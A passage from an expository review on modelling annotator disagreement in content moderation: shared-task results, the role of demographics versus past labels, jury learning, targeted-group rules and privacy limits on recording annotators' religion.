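The overall winner of both tasks was Opt-ICL, which Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, built on a language model with 12 billion parameters. DeMeVa, by Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, came second and also used a large language model. The best system on the two small datasets was twinhter, a much smaller model of the BERT type that Nguyen and Dang (2025), in *twinhter at LeWiDi-2025*, fine-tuned for the contest. These are the scores for individual annotators' labels, where lower is better:

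| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| DeMeVa | 0.172 | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| twinhter | 0.228 | 0.319 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| McMaster | 0.213 | 0.311 | 0.199 | 0.343 |
| Most frequent label | 0.239 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.345 |
| Random label | 0.352 | 0.499 | 0.367 | 0.497 |

On sarcasm, Opt-ICL was wrong by an average of about 0.8 points on the six-point scale, compared with 1.2 points for predicting the most frequent label. On irony, it made about 27 fewer mistakes per thousand labels than the baseline and was the only system that did significantly better. DeMeVa and McMaster were statistically tied with the baseline. The two small datasets had only 50 test texts each, so their scores are less certain.

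The baseline may be stronger than its name suggests. Nguyen and Dang describe it as predicting each annotator's most frequent label, which would adjust for annotators who see irony very often or very rarely. As with accuracy, a system can also get a good error rate by always predicting the common label, so these figures do not measure how well the systems recognised the replies that an annotator found ironic.

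Systems did better at predicting how annotators' labels would split. On irony, Opt-ICL's distance was 0.422, 19% lower than the baseline's 0.518, and seven of the nine entries beat the baseline. Another system, PromotionGo, tied for first place with 0.428, although it used no explicit information about annotators. As in the experiments on the Gab Hate Corpus, a model could predict how much people would disagree without information about who they were. The three leading systems overall instead predicted each annotator's label and then averaged the predictions.

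### What a model learns from earlier labels

Opt-ICL puts an annotator's earlier labels in the language model's prompt. Sorensen and Choi prepared the system in three steps:

1. They trained the model on more than 40 other datasets in which answers vary, arranged so that it had to infer a pattern from examples.
2. They trained it further on each contest dataset, with only one annotator's labels in each training example.
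3. For each prediction, they gave it the annotator's demographic details, as many of that person's labels as would fit and the new text. They then read off the model's probability for each possible answer.

The prompt held about 16 earlier labels for irony and about 30 for the other datasets. To find out which information mattered, the researchers removed parts of the prompt:

| Information about the annotator | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
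|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many past labels and demographics | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| Many past labels only | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
| One past label and demographics | 0.185 | 0.305 | 0.216 | 0.321 |

Cutting the history to one label made every score worse. Removing the demographics had a significant effect only on irony, and that effect was small. With past labels but no training on the contest's own irony data, the error rose to 0.316, the same as the baseline's.

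The prompt behind the paraphrase result included the annotator's identifier. The model had trained on hundreds of labels from each of the four annotators, so it could in principle have used the identifier to recall their habits. Its error still nearly doubled when the prompt included only one past label, so it relied much more on examples in the prompt than on what it had learned about each annotator in training.

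DeMeVa used ten past labels per annotator and no additional training. Ignatev and colleagues found that the models picked up some annotators' labelling habits. In the paraphrase data, one annotator often used 0 for unrelated questions that others would have given a negative score. The models reproduced this habit, and they never predicted 0 for two annotators who rarely used it. They were worse at predicting disagreement about texts that look straightforward. For example, one post recalled the days of silver rupees and drew the reply "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators called the reply ironic, but the models often predicted a unanimous answer in such cases.

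An annotator's habit of using 0 reflects how they use the scale, not what they think about the questions. Ten examples can reveal this habit, but they are less likely to reveal that the annotator objects to a particular subject, because that subject may not come up. A model can therefore get a good average score by learning who is strict and who is lenient, without learning what they disagree about.

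### When the input contains the annotator's reasons

The success of twinhter on the small datasets probably comes from the annotators' explanations in its input rather than from a better understanding of individuals. Annotators in those datasets wrote a sentence explaining each label, and Nguyen and Dang added it to the text they gave the model. They describe the same input for every text, so the input apparently included explanations for the labels the model had to predict. One annotator justified a paraphrase score of −1 with the words "The companies are different," from which a model can infer that the score is unlikely to be 5.

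On the two datasets without explanations, twinhter scored close to the most-frequent-label baseline (0.228 against 0.239 for sarcasm, and 0.319 against 0.316 for irony). Opt-ICL also used explanations, but only those attached to earlier labels. An organisation predicting what someone would think of a new comment does not have that person's explanation of their answer, so twinhter's scores on the small datasets are weak evidence of how well it would work for this use.

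### Past labels against demographics

Other teams disagreed with Sorensen and Choi about demographics. The McMaster team built a smaller model that used annotators' characteristics and found that nationality and ethnicity improved its predictions most. NLP-ResTeam often got better results from a summary of annotators' past labelling than from their demographics, though the best choice depended on the measure.

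These findings are compatible if demographics mainly substitute for an annotator's past labels. Opt-ICL already had those labels and gained little from nationality, while McMaster's model did not have them in its prompt and so had more to gain. Even so, McMaster's error on irony was only 0.005 below the baseline. Nationality may also have given its model information about the texts, because the irony data cover nine languages and 25 regional varieties.

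A larger test by Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, supports this reading. The researchers combined five datasets with 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators, who had judged intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They trained a language model with eight billion parameters to predict individual labels from the text, either alone or with the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identifier for the annotator, or both. Demographics improved the predictions on all five tasks, but identifiers improved them much more, and using both was no better than using the identifier alone.

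The improvement from demographics came mostly from annotators whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data, so their demographic profile identified them individually. Unique profiles are common in small groups. Two genders, six age bands, five racial categories and five levels of education make 300 combinations, more than the 262 people who rated offensiveness. A model can learn that one 62-year-old woman with a doctorate rarely takes offence without learning anything about older women or people with doctorates.

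### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what holds for a group on average holds for each of its members. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men call a certain remark toxic. A survey of a few thousand people would show the difference clearly, but guessing "toxic" for every woman and "not toxic" for every man would be right only 55% of the time.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing annotators' demographic groups helps to predict their individual ratings. They used toxicity ratings from the survey by Kumar and colleagues, in which 5,002 Americans gave about 22 ratings each. They added a layer for each demographic group to the multi-task model, between its shared encoder and the annotators' separate layers. All annotators aged 25 to 34, for example, shared one group layer. As a control,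 they also assigned annotators to random groups of the same sizes.

If e is the encoder's representation of a comment, W_g the group's layer and w_a the annotator's weights, the score is

w_a · (W_g e) = (W_gᵀ w_a) · e.

The right-hand side has the form of an ordinary annotator-specific layer, so adding the group layer does not let the model represent any view that the annotator's own weights could not. It may help the model predict annotators with few labels, because it can also learn from the labels of others in their group. If members of a demographic group judge toxicity in similar ways, grouping annotators by demographics should work better than grouping them at random.

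Adding group layers made no significant difference for any group defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. For women, macro-F1 was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with gender groups and 62.4 with random groups. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. Scores for very small groups varied widely, however, so the test could have missed a benefit for the 23 non-binary annotators.

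Demographic information may still be useful, because the model already had each person's labels and Orlikowski and colleagues did not test group information by itself. They considered one characteristic at a time, so they could have missed patterns specific to, say, older men without a degree. The comments covered toxicity in general, and the researchers expect group layers to help more with comments about the groups themselves. All the annotators lived in the United States, and the researchers did not test religion or nationality.

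Later work has not settled when demographic information helps prediction. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, report that it improves predictions of hate speech labels in some settings and acts as noise in others. They relate the difference to how researchers split the data and design the model.

### Annotators the model has never seen

Every annotator in the 2025 contest's test data had also supplied training labels, so, as Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge, the contest did not measure how well systems predict new people's labels. This matters in practice because most users of a platform have never labelled anything for its operator.

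In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski and colleagues repeated their experiment with entirely different people in the training and test data. Adding age, gender, race and education gave a negligible improvement over the text alone, even though demographics should be most useful for new people, who have no record. Annotator identifiers did not help either, as expected, because the model had never seen the new ones.

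Prompting may offer a way around this problem. A system like Opt-ICL could make predictions for a new person from a few of their labels, without further training. Sorensen and Choi mention this possibility but did not test it. Their irony result with one past label comes fairly close to a test, because the prompt contained no identifier and little other information about who the annotator was. The error was 0.305, 0.011 below the baseline but 0.016 above the error with a fuller history. A true test would use annotators whose labels were absent from training and measure how many labels each must supply before the predictions improve.

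### The 2023 contest on hate speech and abuse

The previous LeWiDi contest concerned offence, but it did not score predictions for individual annotators. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023) describes four datasets: tweets about Brexit labelled for hate speech, Arabic tweets labelled for sexism, abusive conversations with chatbots, and tweets that more than 800 crowd workers labelled as offensive or not. Thirty teams predicted how the annotators' labels were split, and the main score was cross-entropy.

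The official baseline was easy to beat because it predicted the most common label with complete certainty. On the crowd workers' tweets it scored 7.385, while the best system scored 0.472 (lower is better). The scoring formula replaced a probability of 0 with 10⁻⁹ to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, so each wrong prediction by the baseline scored −ln(10⁻⁹), or about 20.7. The baseline's average therefore implies that about 36% of the labels were "offensive" (7.385 / 20.7). Giving every tweet a 0.36 probability of being offensive would have scored about 0.65. Because annotators often disagreed, even a perfect forecast would have scored about 0.34. The best system thus closed somewhat more than half of the gap between a constant guess and a perfect forecast.

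The Brexit data came from six annotators: three Muslim immigrants in the United Kingdom and a control group of three. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants saw hate speech and the control group did not. Many of these tweets had hashtags such as "#illegals" and "#rapists". Six people cannot represent two populations, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of being Muslim from that of being an immigrant. The contest scored systems only on how the annotators split, so it did not reward them for learning which group saw hate speech.

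*SafeWebUH at SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Shahriar and Solorio, 2023), a contest entry, compared separate models for each annotator with direct training on soft labels. Shahriar and Solorio report that averaging the separate models' predictions reduced cross-entropy from 0.309 to 0.169 on the Brexit tweets and from 0.575 to 0.268 on the Arabic ones. With additional information about the annotators' labels, the Brexit score fell to 0.083. These results would be remarkable, since the contest's best scores were 0.235 on the Brexit tweets and 0.469 on the Arabic ones.

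The score of 0.083 is almost certainly not comparable with the others. The six annotators disagreed about 31% of the Brexit tweets. Even when only one annotator disagreed with the other five, a perfect forecast has a cross-entropy of 0.45, so the lowest possible average across all the tweets is about 0.14. Shahriar and Solorio did not submit the separate models' predictions to the contest and may have calculated their scores differently. The additional information also included whether each annotator had called the same tweet offensive or aggressive, which is nearly as revealing as an explanation. The separate models did slightly worse than direct training on both datasets when measured against the majority label.

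### Separating consistent views from carelessness

Even a perfect model of someone's views would fail to predict their slips. Repeated labels show roughly how much accuracy is possible. Suppose that an annotator has a settled answer to every yes-or-no question but records the wrong one with probability e, independently each time. Two labels for the same text then agree with probability

(1 − e)² + e².

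Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators repeated their earlier label 93.4% of the time, which puts e, the lowest error rate a model could have, at about 3.4%. With the 75% consistency that Xu and Jurgens cite for other tasks, e is about 15%. The reports on the 2025 contest contain no estimate of how consistently its irony annotators would have repeated their labels, so it is unclear how much of the winner's 28.9% error was avoidable.

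Repetition alone has limits as a test. People may remember their first answer, and someone who misunderstood the instructions may make the same mistake twice. Asking for reasons gives more information. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, created the contest's inference dataset to separate errors from legitimate differences:

1. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of texts and explained each label in a sentence. They could choose more than one label, and they produced 1,933 explanations.
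2. At least a month later, the same people read all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.
3. The researchers counted a label for a pair as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation. If even one of them did, the label stood.

Annotators read that newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" and assessed the statement that they can cost as much as $5. Only one annotator marked this as a contradiction, because "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5." On the second reading, the same annotator rejected that reasoning, presumably because a low minimum price doesn't rule out a much higher maximum. Under the researchers' rule, the label counted as an error, although two of the other three annotators accepted the reasoning.

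When annotators checked their own explanations, they upheld 88.6% of them. Removing the rest raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers instead kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, agreement rose to 0.69. Part of that increase is automatic, since the rule removes labels that other people reject. Both rules left some texts with more than one valid label, and texts still had 1.5 labels on average after the annotators' own checks.

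The procedure cannot fully distinguish carelessness from a change of mind. Annotators saw one another's reasons before judging their own, so some may have rejected a label because a colleague persuaded them. Chew and colleagues use the two rounds to estimate how consistent annotators are with themselves and with one another, which requires less from the data than declaring particular labels wrong.

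The 2025 contest used only the first-round labels, so a system could lose points for failing to predict an answer that the annotator later rejected. Scoring systems only on labels that the annotators still accepted would better measure how well the systems had learned the annotators' views.

Whether annotators check their own labels or each other's matters even more for judgements of offence. If one of five annotators objects to a joke about religion and can explain why, the other four may say that the explanation makes no sense to them. Requiring their approval would bring back the majority vote, whereas asking the annotator to review the label would remove accidental errors and keep a considered objection.

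## Who should decide when annotators conflict?

A system can keep every annotator's view, but its operator must still remove a disputed post or leave it up. Any rule for deciding favours some people's judgements over others'. In the main test of one such rule, panels designed by moderators reversed about one in seven of an ordinary classifier's decisions. There is a good case for giving extra weight to the people a post is about. But those people often disagree with one another, and for posts about religion the operator would need to know its annotators' religious beliefs.

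### Six rules and one post

*ModelCitizens* includes a post that tells women not to wear the hijab and calls it a symbol of oppression. Suppose a system predicts the views of 100 annotators, ten of them Muslim. Seven of the ten Muslims and 27 of the other 90 would remove the post.

| Rule | Share for removal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all annotators | 34% | Stays up |
| Average, with removal above 30% | 34% | Removed |
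| Panel of 12 with five Muslims | 47% | Stays up |
| Panel of 12 with seven Muslims | 53% | Removed |
| Targeted group (Muslims) | 70% | Removed |
| User's own setting | Not used | Stays up, but some users hide it |
| Referral to a person | Not used | The reviewer decides |

The panel figures are calculated as if each member were typical of their group. For example, if five of the 12 members are Muslim, the share is (5 × 0.7 + 7 × 0.3) / 12, or 47%.

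An averaged model such as FLEAD can estimate the overall share, which is enough for the first two rules and can help choose which posts to refer. A panel or a vote of the targeted group requires separate predictions for individuals and a record of their religions.

The targeted group's verdict also depends on how the operator defines the group, since the post is about women as well as Muslims. Suppose 50 of the non-Muslim annotators are women, and 15 of those women would remove the post. If everyone who is Muslim or a woman votes, 22 of 60 people (37%) favour removal, and the post stays up.

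The example assumes that annotators said whether they would remove the post. Most datasets record only whether annotators found a text offensive, hateful or toxic, and someone may find the post insulting but think people should be free to criticise the hijab. Answers can depend heavily on which question is asked. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which annotators were less likely to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited.

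### Jury learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, developed a method that lets an operator choose the panel openly. They trained it on the American survey by Kumar and colleagues, in which five people rated the toxicity of each of 107,620 comments from 0 to 4. The method has three steps:

1. A model learns to predict each annotator's rating of a new comment. It combines a representation of the text with one of the annotator and one of the groups the annotator belongs to.
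2. The operator fills the seats of a jury, usually 12, by describing who should sit in them, such as "a Black woman" or "a conservative".
3. The program draws 100 juries at random that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. The verdict is the median of the 100 averages.

In their tests, the researchers counted a comment as toxic if this final score was at least 1, which means "slightly toxic". Strong objections carry more weight than mild ones, so a minority of jurors can decide the result. If three of the twelve jurors gave a comment the maximum of 4 and the other nine gave it 0, the average would be exactly 1, enough to count as toxic.

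Jury learning's predictions for individual annotators were wrong by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gave everyone the same prediction. A version that knew the annotators' groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. The standard classifier was much less accurate for some groups than others, with an error of 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

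Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design a jury for an imaginary platform, and 16 of the designs were usable. The moderators specified jurors' race, gender and politics. The share of non-White people in their juries was 2.9 times that in the original data, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as large. Ten of the moderators said they had prioritized groups targeted in the sample comments.

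On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. The reversals tended to involve divisive comments. Two annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time about comments whose verdict changed, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

The 13.6% figure probably overstates the effect of choosing different jurors, because the comparison changed the model as well as the panel. In predicting the average rating of an ordinary group of ten annotators, jury learning had an error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. Some verdicts would therefore have changed even with a jury that matched the original annotators, but the researchers did not report how many.

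Gordon and colleagues suggest that a jury's make-up could vary with the subject, so that members of religious groups judge comments about religion. Their data could not support this because the survey did not record which religion people followed.

The program can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. For the hijab post, replacing two of the seven non-Muslims on the first panel would be enough. This would show an operator that the result depended heavily on the choice of panel.

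### Predicting what the targeted group would say

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, automated the choice of which annotators to consult. One model predicts which group or groups a comment might harm. A second predicts how individual annotators would rate the comment, using a written description of each person's background and online experience. The system then looks up the predicted ratings for annotators in those groups.

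The researchers used the same survey as Gordon and colleagues. They compared their system with a baseline that saw only the text, and they report improvements of 22% and 33%. These are reductions in the average size of the error, not gains in the share of correct answers:

| Quantity predicted | Error, text only | Error, with annotator information | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator's rating | 0.88 | 0.69 | 22% |
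| Variance of the ratings a comment received | 1.16 | 0.78 | 33% |
| Average rating by members of the targeted group | 0.76 | 0.59 | 22% |

The last row is the most relevant to a rule that lets the targeted group decide. An error of 0.59 is still large when only one point separates "not toxic" from "slightly toxic". The ratings used to measure that error are also noisy, because each comment had about five raters and only some belonged to the targeted group.

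The first model can also misidentify the group. In a sample of 100 comments, it identified exactly the right groups in 58% of cases and at least some of them in 81%. Religious groups made up 23% of the groups it missed.

The system has a more basic problem with comments about religious groups. It finds members of a group by matching the group's name against the annotators' descriptions, which do not include religion. For a comment about Muslims, it would presumably find no matching annotators.

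Fleisig and colleagues suggest using predictions to flag comments on which the targeted group probably disagrees with the majority, so that an operator can collect more opinions or send the comments to a human moderator. They do not propose that predictions replace the people concerned.

### Do members of a targeted group agree?

The two main arguments for listening to targeted groups are that their members bear the consequences of hateful posts and that they are likely to understand the context better. The second argument is stronger if members agree with one another, but several studies suggest that they often do not.

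Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied three reclaimed slurs, insults that some members of the targeted group now use among themselves. The three words are used against gay people, Black people and women respectively. For each word, six to nine members of the communities concerned judged 100 posts, with 21 annotators in total.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. When annotators had to imagine that the writer belonged to their own community, alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 on whether software should report the post as hate speech. When they imagined an outsider, it was 0.24 for the slur against gay people, 0.25 for the one against women and −0.06 for the one against Black people. The researchers had picked posts that a classifier scored as either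 highly toxic or not toxic, rather than borderline ones.

Some of this disagreement came from missing context. Two annotators assigned opposite labels to a tweet about a "lemonade moment" because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Seven interviews also showed differences in experience and in where people drew the boundaries of their community. One trans interviewee thought the slur against gay people was gay men's to reclaim, and so felt like an outsider to it.

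The study was small, and Chance and colleagues recruited through networks for AI researchers, so the annotators do not represent their communities. It also had no comparison group of outsiders, so it cannot show whether community members agree more or less than other people would. It does show that choosing annotators from the right community is not enough to produce a reliable single label.

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, did include outsiders. They formed three pools of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control group who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments. The researchers had chosen two thirds of the comments because they mentioned one of the two communities.

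The pools differed little on average. The control group's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.99 times those of the African American pool, and only the first difference was statistically significant. The control group was less likely than either of the other pools to label comments as identity attacks, but more likely than the African American pool to label them as insults.

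A small average difference between groups can hide larger differences on individual comments that cancel out. For about 12% of comments, a community's average toxicity rating differed from the control group's by at least one point on a four-point scale, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Each average came from only five people, so chance would produce some gaps this large even between two identical pools, and Goyal and colleagues did not test how many.

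Two of their examples concern Christianity and homosexuality. One comment joked that Jesus had told people to love their neighbours unless the neighbours were gay. Four of the five control raters called it toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did, presumably because they saw it as mocking prejudice. Another comment questioned what a gay priest gives up by not marrying. No control rater called it toxic, but four of the five LGBTQ raters did. Before giving the decision to the targeted group, someone would have to settle whether the joke targets gay people or Christians.

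*ModelCitizens*, which recorded annotators' religion, provides a more direct test of whether it matters whose labels a classifier learns from. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders judged each post, including posts about Muslims and Jews, and the two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts. The researchers then trained the same language model on different labels and tested how often it matched the members' verdicts:

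- 72.3% when it trained on outsiders' labels
- 74.9% when it trained on a majority vote of both groups
- 75.2% when it trained on members' labels

The difference between the last two is about two posts in a test set of 669. Excluding the outsiders' labels therefore improved the results by almost nothing, perhaps because six labels per post contain less noise than three. The results were more clearly worse without the members' labels.

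These results weaken the idea that a targeted group shares one view, but not the argument that people who bear the consequences deserve a greater say. An operator who accepts that argument would need enough members of the group to represent its internal disagreements, and a rule for settling them.

### Letting users decide, or asking a person

Some platforms let each user choose what to hide, by setting a limit on toxicity or blocking certain words. Users who dislike the hijab post can avoid it without imposing their judgement on everyone else. But other people still see the post, so the setting doesn't help a Muslim woman whose neighbours or colleagues read it. It also isn't enough when the law requires removal.

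Chance and colleagues point out that personal settings shift the work of moderation onto the people who receive the abuse. A filter can also hide a community's own speech. They cite a participant in an earlier study who objected to a switch to filter out an anti-Black slur because it would also hide Black users' reclaimed uses of the word.

The remaining option is to refer posts to human reviewers, but there are far more posts than people can read, so there must be some way to choose which to refer. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) argue that the reasons for a disagreement matter as well as its size. They gave five copies of a language model different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove a post and wrote a justification, and another program measured how similar the justifications were.

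If the copies split three to two on a post but wrote similar justifications, the researchers treat the split as a possible conflict of values. They argue that a better model could not resolve such a conflict, because somebody has to choose which values come first. If the justifications differ, the copies may have understood the post differently, and more context could help.

Wawer and Chudziak tested whether the method could identify which posts, about a quarter of a set of 1,000, human annotators had disagreed on most. Given one post from that quarter and one from the rest, the method ranked the more disputed post higher about 72% of the time, compared with 66% when using only the split in the five votes and 50% for guessing. The test measured how much people disagreed but not why, so it does not show that the method finds conflicts of values. Similar wording can also hide different reasons.

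Operators who refer conflicts to a reviewer still need a decision rule, because in a dispute about values the reviewer is one more person with an opinion. The operator has to tell reviewers whether to follow their own judgement, a written policy or the views of the people concerned.

### Prejudice, stereotypes and the case for a common rule

Keeping every annotator's view means keeping prejudiced views too. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that if an operator selects racist jurors, the resulting model will be racist. But they argue that majority voting already lets prejudice into a model without showing whose it is, whereas a jury makes the choice of jurors visible. An operator can also store an opinion for research without counting it as a vote.

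Prejudiced annotators are hard to exclude because a label doesn't show why someone chose it. Someone who would leave the hijab post up may dislike Muslims, or may have worn a hijab unwillingly and agree with the post. Deciding which of these opinions counts as prejudice can amount to settling the original dispute over the post.

Giving seats to groups may also encourage the stereotype that all Muslims or all women think alike. Jury learning reduces this risk by predicting each individual's judgment and showing how far the members of each group differ. But its verdict is the median of many randomly drawn juries, so it mostly reflects each group's average opinion, weighted by its number of seats. A Muslim who disagrees with most other Muslims has little influence on the result.

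With a written rule, as in prescriptive annotation, operators don't have to assign jury seats by identity. The same standard applies to everyone, and people can read it before they post. Someone whose post breaks the rule can argue that the operator misread the post or the rule. A jury's verdict is harder to contest because it consists of predicted ratings without reasons. Gordon and colleagues propose that operators publish the make-up of their juries and let the public try out others. That would help people challenge the choice of jurors, but it would not tell them what was wrong with a post.

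Written rules also leave room for disagreement. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared AI models that applied the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and cited the rules behind each decision. The correlation between how often Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 cited each rule was 0.87 when they reached the same decision. It was 0.48 when they disagreed, so in those cases they were often relying on different parts of the policy. A shared policy can therefore shift a dispute from values to which rule applies.

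An operator could combine the two approaches by enforcing a published rule and using predictions for individuals to find posts where the rule's result differs sharply from what the people concerned would want. It could use those posts to decide where to reconsider the rule. The targeted group would then influence the policy without voting on every post, and users would still have a published rule to cite.

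All of these arrangements still require a value judgement. An operator using a jury makes it when choosing the panel rather than when judging each post, and one using federated alignment makes it when setting each group's weight. In the hijab example, an operator who chooses a panel with seven Muslims rather than five has in effect decided to remove the post. Fixing the panel's makeup before looking at any posts would make it harder to steer particular results, but it would still favour some views. Gordon and colleagues warn that platforms might use a jury to avoid blame, and say the organisation remains responsible for what its classifier does.

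### Recording annotators' religion

An operator cannot give Muslims seats on a panel without knowing which annotators are Muslim. Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits organisations from processing data that reveal religious or philosophical beliefs unless an exception applies. Exceptions include the person's explicit consent and some scientific research with safeguards. The article may also cover a record of someone's judgements about remarks on Islam, because those judgements could reveal the person's religion even if nobody asked about it.

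Fleisig and colleagues note that members of a group facing serious persecution may not be safe if they identify themselves to label data. Removing names offers limited protection, since an attacker can combine a detailed profile with other records to identify someone. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* adds that repeated requests for minority opinions can become a burden, especially if the people who give them don't get a better service in return.

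One precaution is to keep annotators' identities from the people who use their labels. Goyal and colleagues had an outside company recruit the annotators and assign them to pools, and the researchers received only labels with pseudonyms. The company told annotators that it was using their identity to assign them to a pool. The same arrangement could work for religion, although the company would still hold the sensitive data.

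Fleisig and colleagues tested whether less invasive questions could replace some personal data. They used survey answers about the websites people visit, whether they have seen or received toxic comments, and whether they think such comments are a problem. These are the errors in predicting one annotator's rating:

| Information about the annotator | Error |
|---|---|
| None (text only) | 0.88 |
| Importance of religion | 0.92 |
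| All demographic answers | 0.79 |
| All survey answers | 0.79 |
| Race, social media use and whether toxic posts are a problem | 0.79 |
| All demographic and survey answers | 0.69 |

The survey answers were as useful as the demographic ones, and knowing only how important religion was to someone did not help. The researchers highlight the set of three answers as a way to collect less information, but one of the three is race, which EU law protects in the same way as religion. The survey answers alone therefore look safer.

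Even harmless questions can identify people when their answers are combined. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of demographic and survey answers belonged to more than one annotator, so a full set usually identified one person. The model may therefore have learned to recognise individuals by their answers, as Orlikowski and colleagues found with unusual demographic profiles, and this could explain part of the improvement to 0.69. With only the three selected answers, an average of 31 annotators shared each combination, although the numbers varied widely.

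Less invasive questions can improve predictions of what a particular annotator would say, which would suit an operator who wants to estimate how divided people are or to find likely objectors. But they cannot establish that an annotator is Muslim, so an operator who wants to guarantee Muslims a say on posts about Islam would still have to ask about religion.
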